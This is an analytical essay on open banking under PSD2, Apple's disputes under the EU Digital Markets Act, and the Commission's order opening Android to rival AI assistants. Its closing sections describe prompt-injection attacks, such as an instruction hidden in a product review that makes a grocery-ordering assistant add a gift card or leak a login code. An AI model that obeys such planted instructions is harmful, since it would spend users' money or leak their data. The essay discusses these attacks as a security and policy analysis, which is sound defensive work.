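Before open banking, budgeting apps relied on screen scraping, which meant logging in with the customer's password. This gave an app far more access than it needed, since it could often use the same password to make payments as well as check balances. To the bank, the app looked like the customer. AI agents that log in as their users now create the same problem for other online services. To cut off one app, a customer had to change the password, which cut off all the others.

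Many apps bought their data from an aggregator, a company that connects many apps to many banks, so one aggregator could hold the passwords of millions of people. Plaid, an American aggregator, denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $58 million to settle claims that it had collected more data than apps needed and had obtained passwords through screens that looked like those of banks.

Banks objected to scraping, partly for security reasons and partly because some scrapers competed with them. German banks' standard terms forbade customers to enter their PINs on independent payment sites. In July 2016 Germany's competition authority ruled that these terms unlawfully restricted competition, a decision that protected scrapers without making scraping safer.

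The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, gave third parties a conditional right of access to customers' payment accounts. Most of its rules applied from January 2018 and its authentication rules from September 2019, according to the Council of the EU.

### A licence and a certificate

PSD2 covers two services. An account information service reads balances and transactions, as a budgeting app does. A payment initiation service asks the bank to send money, for example to a shop. Both need permission from a national financial regulator, which in Britain is the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and both must carry insurance against claims.

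The directive lets licensed companies access accounts without a contract with the bank. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which sets the European Commission's technical rules, forbids banks from creating obstacles to this access, which may include demanding extra registrations. A bank therefore cannot keep a competitor out by setting its own entry requirements, as a platform owner that runs its own certification scheme could.

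A company requesting access to an account identifies itself with a digital certificate, which the bank can check cryptographically. The certificate includes the company's licence number and the name of its regulator. After Brexit, Britain required banks to accept a second kind of certificate from an independent issuer. Under the FCA's *Article 34 Certificates*, the bank must verify that the company has permission for the service, and the issuer must revoke the certificate if that permission ends. But the company is responsible for telling the issuer that its status has changed, so a bank that trusted the certificate alone might find out too late.

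### One payment from start to finish

Suppose a customer owes a garage £300 and chooses to pay by bank on the garage's website. The garage uses a payment initiation company, which connects to the customer's bank, presents its certificate and asks to set up a payment of £300 to the garage. The bank checks the certificate and records the request, but no money moves yet.

The website then sends the customer to the bank's app, which shows the amount and the payee. The bank must apply strong customer authentication, which means at least two independent proofs drawn from something the customer knows, has or is. Here the proofs are the phone and a fingerprint. The approval is valid only for this amount and payee. The payment company never sees the customer's password.

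The bank now gives the payment company a token, a string of characters that works like a ticket for the approved action. The company sends it back with the payment order, and the bank checks that the order matches what the customer approved before sending the £300. The company may never hold the money, and the customer cannot cancel the payment after consenting to it. A thief who stole the token after the payment could not use it to make another.

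A budgeting app gets a token that can only read the accounts the customer has chosen. In the EU, when the customer is not using the app, it may normally fetch data up to four times a day, and the customer must authenticate with the bank again after 180 days. In Britain, the customer reconfirms consent with the app every 90 days. This is more convenient, but if the customer forgets about the app, its provider is responsible for ending the access.

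A customer can withdraw one app's permission without affecting the others. A bank can block a company if it has objective evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access. It can do so before the regulator has examined the case, which matters during a theft, but it must report the incident to the regulator immediately and restore access once the reason for the block no longer applies. The rule is less helpful to a bank that only thinks a company is careless, because carelessness is not in itself unauthorised access. The regulator can also withdraw the company's licence, which should end its access at every bank. On SS7, by contrast, a network that blocked a suspicious address often did not know who was using it.

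### Use and reliability

Most of the British figures come from Open Banking Limited, which the nine largest banks had to set up and fund. It has an interest in open banking's success, and it relies on data that banks supply.

Open Banking Limited counted 40.16 million payments and 18.81 million user connections in June 2026. There are fewer users than connections, because someone who uses the service with two bank brands counts twice. *API Performance Stats* records 2.92 billion successful requests that September. About 0.48% of requests failed, but only 0.08% failed because of technical faults. The other failures include requests that outside companies had made incorrectly.

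Under the technical rules, the interface for outsiders must be as available and as fast as the one customers use. This answers an early complaint that banks had little reason to build good interfaces for their competitors. In September 2026 the British interfaces were available 99.79% of the time, weighted by traffic, equivalent to about an hour and a half of downtime in the month. Some performed poorly, including the account-data interface at Coutts, a private bank, which was down for the equivalent of a full day.

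### Fraud compared with other payments

*Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor* (Delesalle and Davey, 2026) compares open banking fraud in 2025 with fraud in online card purchases and ordinary bank transfers. An earlier Open Banking Limited report (2025) made the same comparison for the first half of that year.

| Period | Open banking: share of payments | Other payments: share of payments | Open banking: share of value | Other payments: share of value |
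|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 0.013% | 0.045% | 0.020% | 0.027% |
| All of 2025 | 0.017% | 0.043% | 0.035% | 0.026% |

Fraud was less common in open banking than elsewhere, but over the full year it accounted for 35p of every £1,000 paid, compared with 26p elsewhere. Open Banking Limited's *OBL publishes JROC report* summarised the first report in the series, which also found slightly more fraud by value in open banking. Delesalle and Davey suggest this is because people use open banking for larger payments, such as transfers to investment accounts. This is plausible, but testing it would require a comparison with payments of similar size that customers made in their bank's own app.

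The data come from banks that volunteered them and cover just over 60% of open banking payments. The comparison figures probably understate fraud elsewhere, because some institutions do not report theirs. The share of fraudulent open banking payments also doubled from 0.012% in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.024% a year later, so the trend is less favourable than the annual average.

In more than two thirds of reported fraud cases, the customer approved the payment after being deceived. In one scam, a message offers the victim a refund, but the step that appears to accept it actually approves an outgoing payment. The licence, certificate and token can all work correctly and the money still goes to a criminal. Payments the customer did not approve are a better measure of whether outsiders are breaking in, and they made up only 0.007% of total payments in early 2026.

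European figures do not show whether giving licensed third parties access to bank accounts has increased fraud. The European Central Bank reported that fraud accounted for 0.001% of the value of credit transfers and 0.033% of the value of card payments in 2024, but the credit transfer figure combines transfers started through third parties with those started directly with the bank. According to the Banque de France's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud*, strong authentication has reduced fraud. This reduction is not a benefit of the access mandate, because the authentication requirement also applies when customers pay in their bank's own app, and the EU could have imposed it without opening accounts to third parties.

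Nobody appears to have measured how much scraping harmed customers before 2018, so the case that the mandate improved security rests mainly on the design. Breaches are also hard to count, because regulators do not routinely publish the individual reports of major security incidents that PSD2 requires companies to send them. No large theft of customer data through the British interfaces appears to have become public, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than a published record of incidents would be.

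### Who pays when something goes wrong

If a customer did not authorise a payment, PSD2 requires the bank to refund it by the end of the next business day, even if the order came through another company. That company must compensate the bank if it was at fault, and the burden is on it to prove that its own part of the process worked. The customer therefore does not have to work out which company failed.

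Banks complain that they pay first and may then have to pursue a small company for the money. The insurance requirement reduces this risk but does not remove it. Banks also have to build and run the interfaces without a contract that would let them set a price.

The banks' complaint is stronger for payments that a customer was deceived into approving. Since October 2024, British rules have generally required the sending bank to reimburse such victims, up to a limit, and the receiving institution to cover half of the reimbursement. The company that initiated the payment does not share the cost.

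Banks also say they have less information to spot such fraud. A NatWest speaker quoted in The Payments Association's *Key insights in navigating fraud in open banking* said that the bank's own app shows how a customer types and moves between screens, while an open banking request does not. The company initiating the payment can partly remedy this by telling the bank what the payment is for and whether the company has a contract with the merchant. Delesalle and Davey report that this information proved useful in a pilot, but companies do not have to provide it in most cases.

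### The scraping that remains

PSD2's access mandate covers only payment accounts that customers can use online, so an app that also shows a customer's mortgage or pension may still collect their password and scrape the data.

The technical rules also preserved a controlled version of scraping. If a bank's interface fails, licensed companies may use the customer's own login page until it recovers. An interface is presumed to have failed when five consecutive requests from outside companies each go unanswered for 30 seconds. The company must still identify itself and log the data it reads. The European Commission included this fallback so that a bank's bad interface would not put competitors out of business. The fallback keeps services running, but it requires banks to maintain a second way for outside companies to reach accounts, unless regulators exempt them because their interfaces work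 well.

The Commission proposed replacement rules in 2023. Its draft would drop the general duty to keep a fallback and give customers a dashboard at their bank that lists every company with access. The rules on conduct would move into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, while licensing would stay in a directive. The European Parliament (2024) explained that differences in national interpretation and enforcement had distorted competition. Berryman (2026) reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that EU governments adopted both texts unanimously on 29 October 2026. As of 2 November, Parliament had not yet voted, and neither text was law.

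### Aggregators as single points of failure

PSD2 did not prescribe one interface for all banks, so an app that wants to serve customers across Europe would have to connect to many slightly different ones. Apps often pay an aggregator to handle these connections. A law meant to spread access among many companies can therefore concentrate it again, this time in aggregators.

An intruder inside a large aggregator could read data from accounts at many banks. The damage would still be smaller than if the aggregator held passwords, because a token for reading an account cannot move money, and a bank can cancel it without locking out the customer. But cancelling tokens does not recover data already copied.

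An aggregator's outage would stop the apps that depend on it, while the banks' own apps and cards kept working. Revoking a dangerous aggregator's licence would cause the same disruption, so a regulator may hesitate to do it when many honest businesses depend on that licence. A similar disruption happened in Britain in June 2020, when the FCA froze the British arm of Wirecard, a German payments company that had collapsed in an accounting scandal. Wirecard issued cards and held money for other companies' apps, so it was not an aggregator, but customers of several of those apps lost access to their money for days.

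### The United States without a public licence

The United States has no federal licence for companies that collect bank data. In October 2024 its consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, finalized a rule under section 1033 of a 2010 law that gives customers a right to their financial data. The rule would have required banks to provide free interfaces, limited what outside companies could do with the data, and made them renew the customer's permission every year. It would also have let banks refuse a company on reasonable security grounds, so much of the vetting would have fallen to businesses that might compete with the applicant.

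Banks sued over the CFPB's data-sharing rule, and the agency reopened it in August 2025. That October, a court blocked enforcement before the first compliance deadline. No bank had yet had to comply when the opinion article *Your bank data are being stolen* (Marchand, 2026) blamed the rule for forcing banks to share data and exposing customers to identity theft. Aggregators had also been collecting such data for many years without the rule.

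Fees are now the main dispute. By August 2026 the CFPB was moving to lift the ban on charging for access, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). The administration was then reviewing the new proposal, as Berry reported in *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (2026). Berry also reported, in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026), that experts expected either banks or financial apps to sue, depending on the fee terms.

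Banks have a reasonable argument for charging aggregators some fee for access to accounts. JPMorgan Chase received 1.89 billion requests from aggregators in June 2025, and customers had prompted only 13% of them, according to an internal memo that CNBC reported. Europe caps the number of requests aggregators can make without a customer prompting them. Fees could also limit this traffic, but high fees might push small apps back to scraping or leave only the largest aggregators able to pay.

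### Which features did the work

Banks can offer tokens and narrow permissions without a mandate, as some American banks did when they built safe interfaces. Narrow permissions probably did the most for security, because they limit what a careless or compromised company can expose. Europe's mandate made this protection available at banks that had little commercial reason to offer it.

A public body licensed the entrants because a bank that did the checking could have excluded its competitors. The British system also shows that a licence works best when banks check it at the moment of access. Open banking authenticates the company that makes each request and ties the request to permission that the customer gave at the bank. Telephone operators also had licences or authorisations, but the SS7 signalling protocols did not authenticate them.

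Clear liability gives companies a reason to maintain these protections after they are licensed. A payment initiation company has to repay the bank if its own failure lets a thief take money, an incentive that operators leasing SS7 addresses lacked. The company has less to lose when a criminal tricks the customer into approving the payment, which is now the more common kind of open banking fraud. The gap in liability may not be the cause, since such scams are also common in ordinary bank transfers, but it gives the company that designs the payment page less reason to make the deception harder.

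## Apple, the Digital Markets Act and the integrity exception

In European open banking, a public regulator decides which companies may connect to bank accounts. Apple has long decided for itself which apps and devices may connect to the iPhone, although it also sells apps, watches and headphones that compete with them. The EU's Digital Markets Act limits this discretion. The European Commission designated Apple as a gatekeeper for its phone operating system, iOS, in September 2023, and Apple's duties began on 7 March 2024. The Act still lets Apple protect the iPhone's integrity, but Apple and the Commission disagree about what "integrity" covers.

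### Two duties and one exception

Article 6(4) requires a gatekeeper to let users install apps and app stores from other companies, and to make them work properly with its operating system. Before this duty applied, Apple's App Store was the only source of apps for almost all iPhone users.

Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to let other companies' products work, free of charge, with the same operating system features that its own products use. The technical route can differ, but the result must be as good. For example, a feature that transfers data more slowly for other companies' products than for Apple's would not comply, according to Wavesblog's competition law commentary *Biting into better interoperability* (2025).

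Both articles contain an integrity exception. Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper protect the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant, hardware or software features when it opens them to outsiders, but only through measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and that it has duly justified. A measure is strictly necessary only if nothing less restrictive would protect the system equally well. It is proportionate only if the protection justifies the burden on competitors and their customers. The gatekeeper has to show that its measure meets these tests, and a rival does not have to prove first that its product is safe.

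A further clause in Article 6(4) lets a gatekeeper offer security settings that help users protect themselves against third-party apps, as long as those settings are not the default and the gatekeeper can justify them. Article 6(7) has no such clause.

### What the Commission ordered in March 2025

On 19 March 2025 the European Commission adopted two specification decisions, which are binding instructions on how a gatekeeper must meet its duties. The decisions did not find that Apple had broken the law or impose a fine. One covers nine iOS features for connected devices such as watches, headphones and televisions. The Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision* (2025) describes how each feature had favoured Apple's own devices.

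Only an Apple Watch, for example, could show the images in an iPhone notification or let its wearer reply. Apple must now give other companies' watches the same functions. AirPods started pairing when brought near an iPhone, while owners of rival headphones first had to download an app. Apple must make pairing as easy for rival headphones. An iPhone also shared its saved Wi-Fi networks, including passwords, with other Apple devices so that they could connect automatically. Apple must let rival devices receive these networks too, subject to the same user permissions that it applies to its own.

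If Apple later improves one of the nine features for its own devices, it must make the improvement available to outsiders as well.

None of this puts another company's code in the iOS kernel, so a faulty watch should not be able to crash an iPhone the way CrowdStrike's driver crashed Windows computers. The main danger is a leak of messages, passwords or location history.

The other decision covers existing features outside those nine, for which developers must request access from Apple one feature at a time. The Commission acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Wavesblog, that a gatekeeper "may have incentives to refuse, delay, or restrict" access for competitors. It accepted the arrangement because Apple had not designed its older features for outsiders to use, but it set conditions on how Apple handles requests. It expects Apple to build new features so that outsiders can use them from the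 start.

### Why integrity is narrower than security

Apple argued that the connected-device measures would endanger its users' security and privacy. The Commission answered that Article 6(7) does not let a gatekeeper refuse access on those grounds. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, quotes the main steps of the Commission's reasoning. It treated integrity as distinct from security and privacy. The Commission also relied on the legislative record, which it read as showing that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as justifications, rejected them, and chosen integrity alone. The Act's wording gives this view some support, since Article 6(4) mentions security separately and Article 6(7) does not.

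The Act's preamble links integrity to protection against unauthorised access, which requires that nobody can compromise the system's security controls. If a watch uses a new interface to read files that its owner never agreed to share, it has bypassed the iPhone's controls, so Apple may restrict or redesign the interface. If the owner agrees to send notifications to the watch and its maker stores them carelessly on a server, the owner has a privacy problem and perhaps a security problem, but the iPhone's controls worked as intended. On the Commission's reading, data protection law deals with the watch's maker, and Apple may not exclude that company in advance.

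The Commission also rejected distrust as a reason for refusal. A gatekeeper cannot justify a restriction merely by saying that other companies are not the gatekeeper and so "cannot be trusted", because trust is a subjective judgment that no outsider can verify. Nor may it choose which eligible companies benefit from Article 6(7). Apple therefore has to identify something about an interface or a product that others can check. (The Commission was more flexible with Google in July 2026, when it let the company certify rival AI assistants before giving them the most sensitive access to Android.)

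The boundary is harder to draw in practice, because a badly secured watch can give an attacker a way into the phone. A weakness in another company's product then threatens the integrity of Apple's. Under another passage in the preamble, both the gatekeeper and the company requesting access should keep security and data protection at a high level when they connect their products. Apple can cite that passage to argue for a broader exception. The Commission can reply that a preamble helps to interpret an article but does not add an exception to it, and that the passage also places responsibility on the company requesting access.

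### Apple's objections and the replies

Apple said in *It's getting personal* (2024), published while the Commission was preparing its decisions, that Meta had made 15 requests for access, more than any other company. It said that granting them all would let Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp read a user's messages and emails, see every call, scan photos and log passwords. This was Apple's understanding of Meta's requests. The Commission's nine features are much narrower, but they include notifications, which often contain the text of a message.

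Apple's best argument is that companies with equal access to data won't necessarily treat it the same way. It says that it processes data on the phone where it can and has chosen not to collect much of what outsiders want. A competitor with the same technical access might copy the data to its servers and use it for advertising. The parity requirement covers what a device can receive from the iPhone, but not what the device's maker then does with the data. European data protection law covers that use, but regulators usually act after a violation, and Apple points out that they have fined Meta repeatedly.

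In the same document, Apple complains that it has to give its ideas away to competitors. This objection is about the mandate's cost to Apple and would apply even if every competitor were trustworthy. Apple has also said it assigned up to 500 engineers to comply with the Act, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says New EU Interoperability Rules 'Bad for Our Products'* (2025).

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, opposes letting the manufacturer make the choice. Budington (2026), in *European Court*, argued for the group that interoperability lets users decide which application serves them best. This works well for a risk that users can see, such as a watch that asks to display their messages, but less well for one that depends on how a company secures its servers. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which intervened in court against Apple, said that Apple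 should compete on trustworthiness. That would mean advertising any privacy advantage its watches have over a rival's and letting customers choose.

Ian Brown, a former professor of information security at Oxford, wrote the most detailed technical reply. In *Security, Privacy and the European Commission's Proposed iOS Interoperability Requirements*, Brown (2025) assessed the Commission's December 2024 draft after interviewing 15 experts, some of whom worked for Meta or Google. He found low to medium risks that Apple could manage by using the controls already in iOS and extending them where necessary. Meta paid for the study and stood to gain from the measures, so this conclusion should be treated with some caution.

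Brown distinguished between giving an outsider a limited ability and giving it data. When an app uses iOS to start playing a video on a television, iOS stays in control and can end the connection. Once the iPhone sends data to another company's device, iOS can no longer control what happens to that data.

One measure worried Brown for that reason. The draft would have made iPhones share permanent identifiers for the Wi-Fi access points they had used. Public services can match many of these identifiers to places, so the list would partly reveal where the owner had been, and a single entry could reveal a visit to an abortion clinic or a mosque. Brown suggested that Apple could restrict the list, for example to recently used networks, and apply the same limit to its own devices. This criticism is more persuasive because it went against the interests of the company that paid for the work.

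In late 2025 Apple chose a blunter solution, saying it would stop copying saved Wi-Fi networks from iPhones to its own watches in the EU. The parity requirement permits this, as it would have permitted Microsoft to remove its own antivirus program from the Windows kernel. The change removes the privacy risk and Apple's advantage, but Apple Watch owners lose a convenient feature.

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will also require companies whose digital products connect to Apple's to sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and, where applicable, to provide automatic security updates. Many of the features in the Commission's decision were due well before then, so for a time the law will require Apple to give access to devices that do not yet have to meet these requirements.

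### Harm since outside app stores opened

iPhone users in the EU have been able to install apps from outside stores since March 2024. The public evidence of harm is thin. Apple has said in a submission on the Act that the Commission's "extreme interpretations" created new vulnerabilities, but a vulnerability is an opportunity for an attack and does not show that one took place. The best-known complaint about an outside store concerned Hot Tub, a pornography app that appeared on one in February 2025. Apple called such apps a danger to children. That may be a good reason to object to them, but it is a dispute about content and not about malware.

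No widely cited study compares malware or fraud on iPhones that use outside stores with iPhones that do not. Even if one found little harm, that would not be enough to show that opening the iPhone was safe. Outside stores appear to have few users, which makes them less attractive to criminals. Apple also still examines every app, wherever it is sold, in a process called Notarization that combines automated checks with human review, and this screening may be what keeps harm low.

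Apple's screening process, Notarization, is itself in dispute. In October 2025, *Complaint against Apple Digital Markets Act* (2025), by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, asked the Commission to investigate it. The Commission had left that question open when it investigated Apple's business terms for outside stores. If the Commission eventually made Apple relax the process, the record since 2024 would be a poor guide to what followed, because Apple's checks were in place for that whole period.

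### What the General Court decided

Apple went to court in November 2023 to challenge its designation as a gatekeeper. It argued, among other things, that Article 6(7) was disproportionate and violated its right to property. At a hearing in October 2025 it said the Act placed "hugely onerous and intrusive burdens" on gatekeepers, according to MacRumors' *Apple Hits Back at EU Law in Court* (2025). The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, dismissed all of Apple's claims on 8 July 2026.

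Apple remains a gatekeeper for iOS and the App Store. In *Judgment of the General Court* (2026), the General Court of the European Union found Apple's objection to Article 6(7) inadmissible because Apple had raised it in the wrong case. The Court did not decide whether Article 6(7) was lawful, what integrity meant or whether Apple's security concerns were justified. A company that challenges a decision may also challenge a legal provision, but only if that provision is the legal basis for the decision or has a direct legal connection with it. The Commission had designated Apple under Article 3, which defines who is a gatekeeper, whereas Article 6(7) sets out what a gatekeeper must do afterwards.

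Apple had complained that this would prevent it from contesting the duty until the Commission accused it of breaking the law. The Court disagreed because the Commission can adopt a specification decision without finding a violation, and a gatekeeper that challenges such a decision can also challenge Article 6(7) in the same case. Apple had already brought a case against the Commission's interoperability specification. FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026) said the group would also intervene in that separate case. Crofts (2026), in *EU’s gatekeeper law survives ‘illegality’ attack; Apple will get another swing*, made the same point about timing. The second case could produce the first ruling on the Commission's narrow view of integrity.

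Apple could also appeal against the July judgment, but only on points of law and within two months and ten days of receiving it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital services* (2026). Apple responded that the Act "goes beyond what is lawful and proportionate", PYMNTS reported, citing Reuters.

The EU's highest court has said more about security under the general ban on abuse of a dominant position, which is separate from the Digital Markets Act. It applied that ban in its February 2025 ruling on Android Auto and Enel's car-charging app. Under the ban, security can itself justify a refusal to provide interoperability.

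| | Abuse of dominance, after the Android Auto ruling | Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty applies | Case by case, after examining the effect on competition | To every gatekeeper's operating system, for any feature its own products use |
| Grounds for refusing access | Security, integrity or technical impossibility | Integrity only, on the Commission's reading |
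| Price | The owner may charge where appropriate | Free |
| Who must justify a refusal | The dominant company | The gatekeeper |

Apple would therefore have a broader defence in a case like Enel's, but it would still have to comply with the Digital Markets Act, which applies alongside the older rules. The defence also would not let Apple refuse merely by citing security if it could build a safe interface.

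### The dispute over Siri AI

On 8 June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, and said that iPhone and iPad users in the EU would not get it with that year's software. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) says that the Commission's reading of the Act would force the company to give any rival assistant the same powers as soon as Siri AI launched, including the power to read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act inside any app.

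Apple warned that attackers can hijack AI systems. One way is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the assistant reads, such as an email, so that the assistant follows them instead of the user's. A hijacked assistant that can only answer questions might mislead the user, but one that can open files and send messages might send the user's photos to a stranger.

Apple proposed an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants would use the same capabilities as Siri AI. The company wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. According to Apple, the Commission rejected this and every other proposal the company made.

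The Commission described the talks differently. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that Apple had been unable to develop solutions that met the EU's privacy and security standards and had "simply asked" for an exemption from its duties for at least 18 months, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. The two accounts overlap, because Siri AI would have had some abilities that its rivals lacked during a gradual introduction, a period that Apple could call a safe transition and the Commission could call an exemption. Apple and the Commission also disagree about whether the Trusted System Agent would have been good enough by the end of that period, which outsiders cannot judge without its technical design.

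The intermediary is a sensible idea in principle. It mediates access, as open banking interfaces do, and as Apple's interface for security products does on the Mac. Much depends on whether Siri AI would have to use it too, since Siri AI reads emails and web pages and so is also exposed to prompt injection. An intermediary that checked every assistant's actions would protect users from a hijacked Siri and treat rivals equally. If it checked only rivals, Apple would need to explain what makes Siri safer. Apple may have a good explanation, such as tests that Siri has passed and rivals have not, but outsiders would need to be able to verify it.

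The delay matters commercially because people may choose an assistant early and keep it. If Siri AI could act inside apps for 18 months before rival assistants could, a better one might arrive too late to win over those users.

Pixel Envy's commentary *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* found Apple's concern a little hollow because the company was still offering Siri AI to Europeans on the Mac, a more open system where outside AI assistants already run. The Mac launch is weak evidence that the concern is insincere. Apple is not a gatekeeper for the Mac's operating system, so launching Siri AI there gives rivals no new right of access. Apple would therefore have reason to launch on the Mac and hold back on the iPhone whether it sincerely thought its own assistant safe and its rivals' access dangerous or wanted only to protect its advantage.

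Withholding the feature hurts Apple by making European iPhones less attractive. This is some evidence that its concern is sincere, but it isn't very strong, because disappointed customers may also press lawmakers to change the Act, as Apple wants. The Act's parity requirement allowed Apple to withhold the feature, which did avoid the security risk in the short term.

### When a security claim is also good business

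A company can benefit from a risk even when the risk is real. Apple's engineers may be right that a rival's watch could leak a user's location, but Apple's managers decide how much to spend on making the connection safe. Apple loses sales if it leaves a problem in its own products unsolved, whereas a problem that affects only a rival's product costs it little and may increase its sales. Apple will therefore tend to fix problems in its own products sooner, even if its engineers are entirely honest. This means a commercial motive may be easier to find in the work a company chooses not to do than in its warnings.

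The most useful evidence is how Apple treats its own products. If saved Wi-Fi networks are too revealing to send to a rival's watch, the same concern applies in part to the Apple Watch, which can also be lost or hacked. A limit is more credible if it covers every watch, not just competitors' watches. A platform owner can sometimes justify treating its own product differently, for instance because it encrypts the data in a way that a rival does not, but it should then be willing to give access to a rival that adopts the same encryption.

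A sincere claim should also be specific enough to test. Zach Meyers, a competition policy researcher whom Brown cites, proposes weighing how likely and how severe a risk is, how far the restriction would reduce it, and how much the restriction would limit developers' ability to compete. Outsiders can apply this test only if they know what the attack is and which milder precautions the company tried. The Commission's draft would have made Apple describe every integrity measure in detail, explain why it was strictly necessary, and provide a version for publication. Independent researchers could then have tried the attack themselves.

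An internal warning carries more weight if engineers wrote it before a competitor asked for access, and less if the company had already given the same access to a non-competing partner. Regulators can demand documents that show this, but outside researchers usually cannot.

Apple's response to a solution may reveal even more about its motives. If an independent laboratory showed that a rival assistant resisted prompt injection as well as Siri AI, a company concerned only about security would have little reason to keep it out. Developers' experience so far is discouraging. FSFE reported in July 2026 that they still met uncertainty, delays and refusals when they asked for iOS features. However, FSFE campaigns for wider access, and some refusals may have been correct. Apple could help settle the matter by publishing its reasons for each refusal and the change that would have led it to agree.

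## The order to open Android to rival AI assistants

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android phones as its own assistant, Gemini. The Commission had already ordered Apple to open iPhone features to other companies' watches and headphones, which mainly receive data from the phone. An AI assistant can also listen through the microphone, read the screen and operate other apps, so anyone who hijacks it can do the same.

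The order is a specification decision under Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act, like the two that Apple received. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) promised "robust safeguards" for privacy, security and the integrity of the device. Google's security engineers say the safeguards have serious gaps.

### What Google has to open

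The European Commission's guide to the decision, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, lists 11 features in four groups. Some commentators count 12 because they treat access to Google's own apps, such as Gmail, as a separate feature. Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none* counted nine in an earlier draft.

| Group | Feature | What an assistant can do with it | Can Google require certification? |
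|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Open on top of the current app and see what the user is looking at | No |
| Invocation | Always-on hotword detection | Start when the user says a set phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Centralised access to app data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and have agreed to share | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Use the screen, location and other signals to make suggestions unasked | Yes |
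| Context | Ambient data | Receive live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Carry out tasks that other apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate another app by imitating the user, in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as Bluetooth or screen brightness | Yes |
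| Resources | System-level on-device models | Use the AI models that come with the phone | No |
| Resources | On-device model implementation | Install and run its own models on the phone | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

The Act's parity rule covers all 11 features on every manufacturer's Android phones. Google may not reserve a feature for the assistant the user has chosen as the default, or make rivals' users take extra steps. Like Apple, Google must also give rivals any function it later adds to these features for itself, and must do so at the same time.

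Google must deliver the features in Android 18, the next major release, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028 at the latest, to let several assistants listen for their own hotwords at once.

In its case for the order, the Commission notes that about 60% of European mobile users have Android devices, which Google uses to distribute Gemini. It says Gemini has almost exclusive access to many of the functions that make an assistant useful, such as acting inside other apps. A rival's assistant could therefore be less useful even if its AI model were better.

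Bruegel (2026), a Brussels economics think tank, adds that people generally carry only one phone, so an AI company has to reach them through that phone's operating system. Bruegel also prefers rules that apply in advance, because an ordinary antitrust case can take a decade to produce a remedy.

Google replies that Android is already open. *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026), written by two Google security executives, says that tens of millions of people a day use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android. Each of those apps runs in a sandbox, which keeps it away from other apps' data. Phone manufacturers also build some outside assistants more deeply into their devices after vetting them. These examples show that rivals can attract users, but a sandboxed assistant cannot use the functions that Google reserves for Gemini, and a developer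 who wants deeper access has to persuade each manufacturer to grant it.

### A grocery order, step by step

Suppose a user has installed a rival assistant and granted it access to the relevant features. While cooking, the user says its hotword and asks it to order everything on the shopping list.

A low-power chip in the phone listens for the hotword by comparing sounds with a stored model of it. When the chip finds a match, the assistant starts and records the request. So far, the assistant has used hotword detection and the microphone.

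Next the assistant needs the shopping list. If the list app shares its data through Android's central store, the assistant can search for the list there. Otherwise it can use screen automation to open the app in a virtual window hidden from the user and read the list from the page.

The supermarket's app may use Android's App Functions to offer the assistant a task, such as adding an item to the basket. This is a form of mediated access, because the supermarket decides which tasks to offer. If it offers none, the assistant can fall back on screen automation, which means it opens the app, reads the search results and presses the buttons itself. Depending on how well Android limits the virtual window, the assistant may then be able to reach anything the user could reach in that app, including old orders, the home address and a saved payment card.

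Background execution lets the assistant keep working after the user returns to cooking. The assistant may also use a model on the phone to interpret the text instead of sending it to a server. A careful assistant would ask the user to approve the basket, price and address before paying.

Using App Functions is like paying with an open banking token, which works only for a particular action. Screen automation is closer to giving an app the bank password. It is much more useful because it works with apps whose developers haven't added support for it, but it is also much harder to limit.

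### Where prompt injection could enter

A language model receives the user's request and the web pages it reads as one body of text, and it cannot reliably identify which parts are instructions. Prompt injection exploits this. In the grocery order, an attacker could write a product review with an instruction for any AI reading it to add a gift card to the basket and send it to a certain email address. The attacker could also hide an instruction in a shared shopping list or a product description, perhaps in type too small for a person to notice.

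The harm an attacker can do depends on the assistant's permissions. With hotword detection alone, an attacker can do little more than start an unwanted recording. In its response to the Commission's consultation, Apple (2026) cites a 2017 Burger King television advertisement that activated viewers' Google Home speakers by asking the speakers about a hamburger. Permission to open on top of another app is more dangerous if the assistant itself is malicious, because it could imitate a bank's login page. In 2022, one banking trojan used fake screens of this kind against more than 1,000 banking apps.

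The context features can expose private information. Central app data may include messages and appointments, and a live view of the screen can reveal a bank balance or a login code. The microphone also picks up speech from people who have not consented.

The action features let an attacker change things as well as see them. An attacker could use structured integration to send a message that appears to come from the user, or screen automation to place an order or start a bank transfer. Even minor settings can be useful to an attacker, since turning on "do not disturb" might silence a bank's fraud warning. The resource features do less harm by themselves, though background execution gives an attacker more time to work while the phone is in a pocket.

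An assistant's permissions are riskier in combination than individually. To steal a login code through prompt injection, an attacker needs an assistant that reads the attacker's text, can see the code and can send it somewhere. If Android blocks any of these steps, the theft fails. For example, Android could hide login codes while an assistant is reading web pages, provided Gemini faced the same limit.

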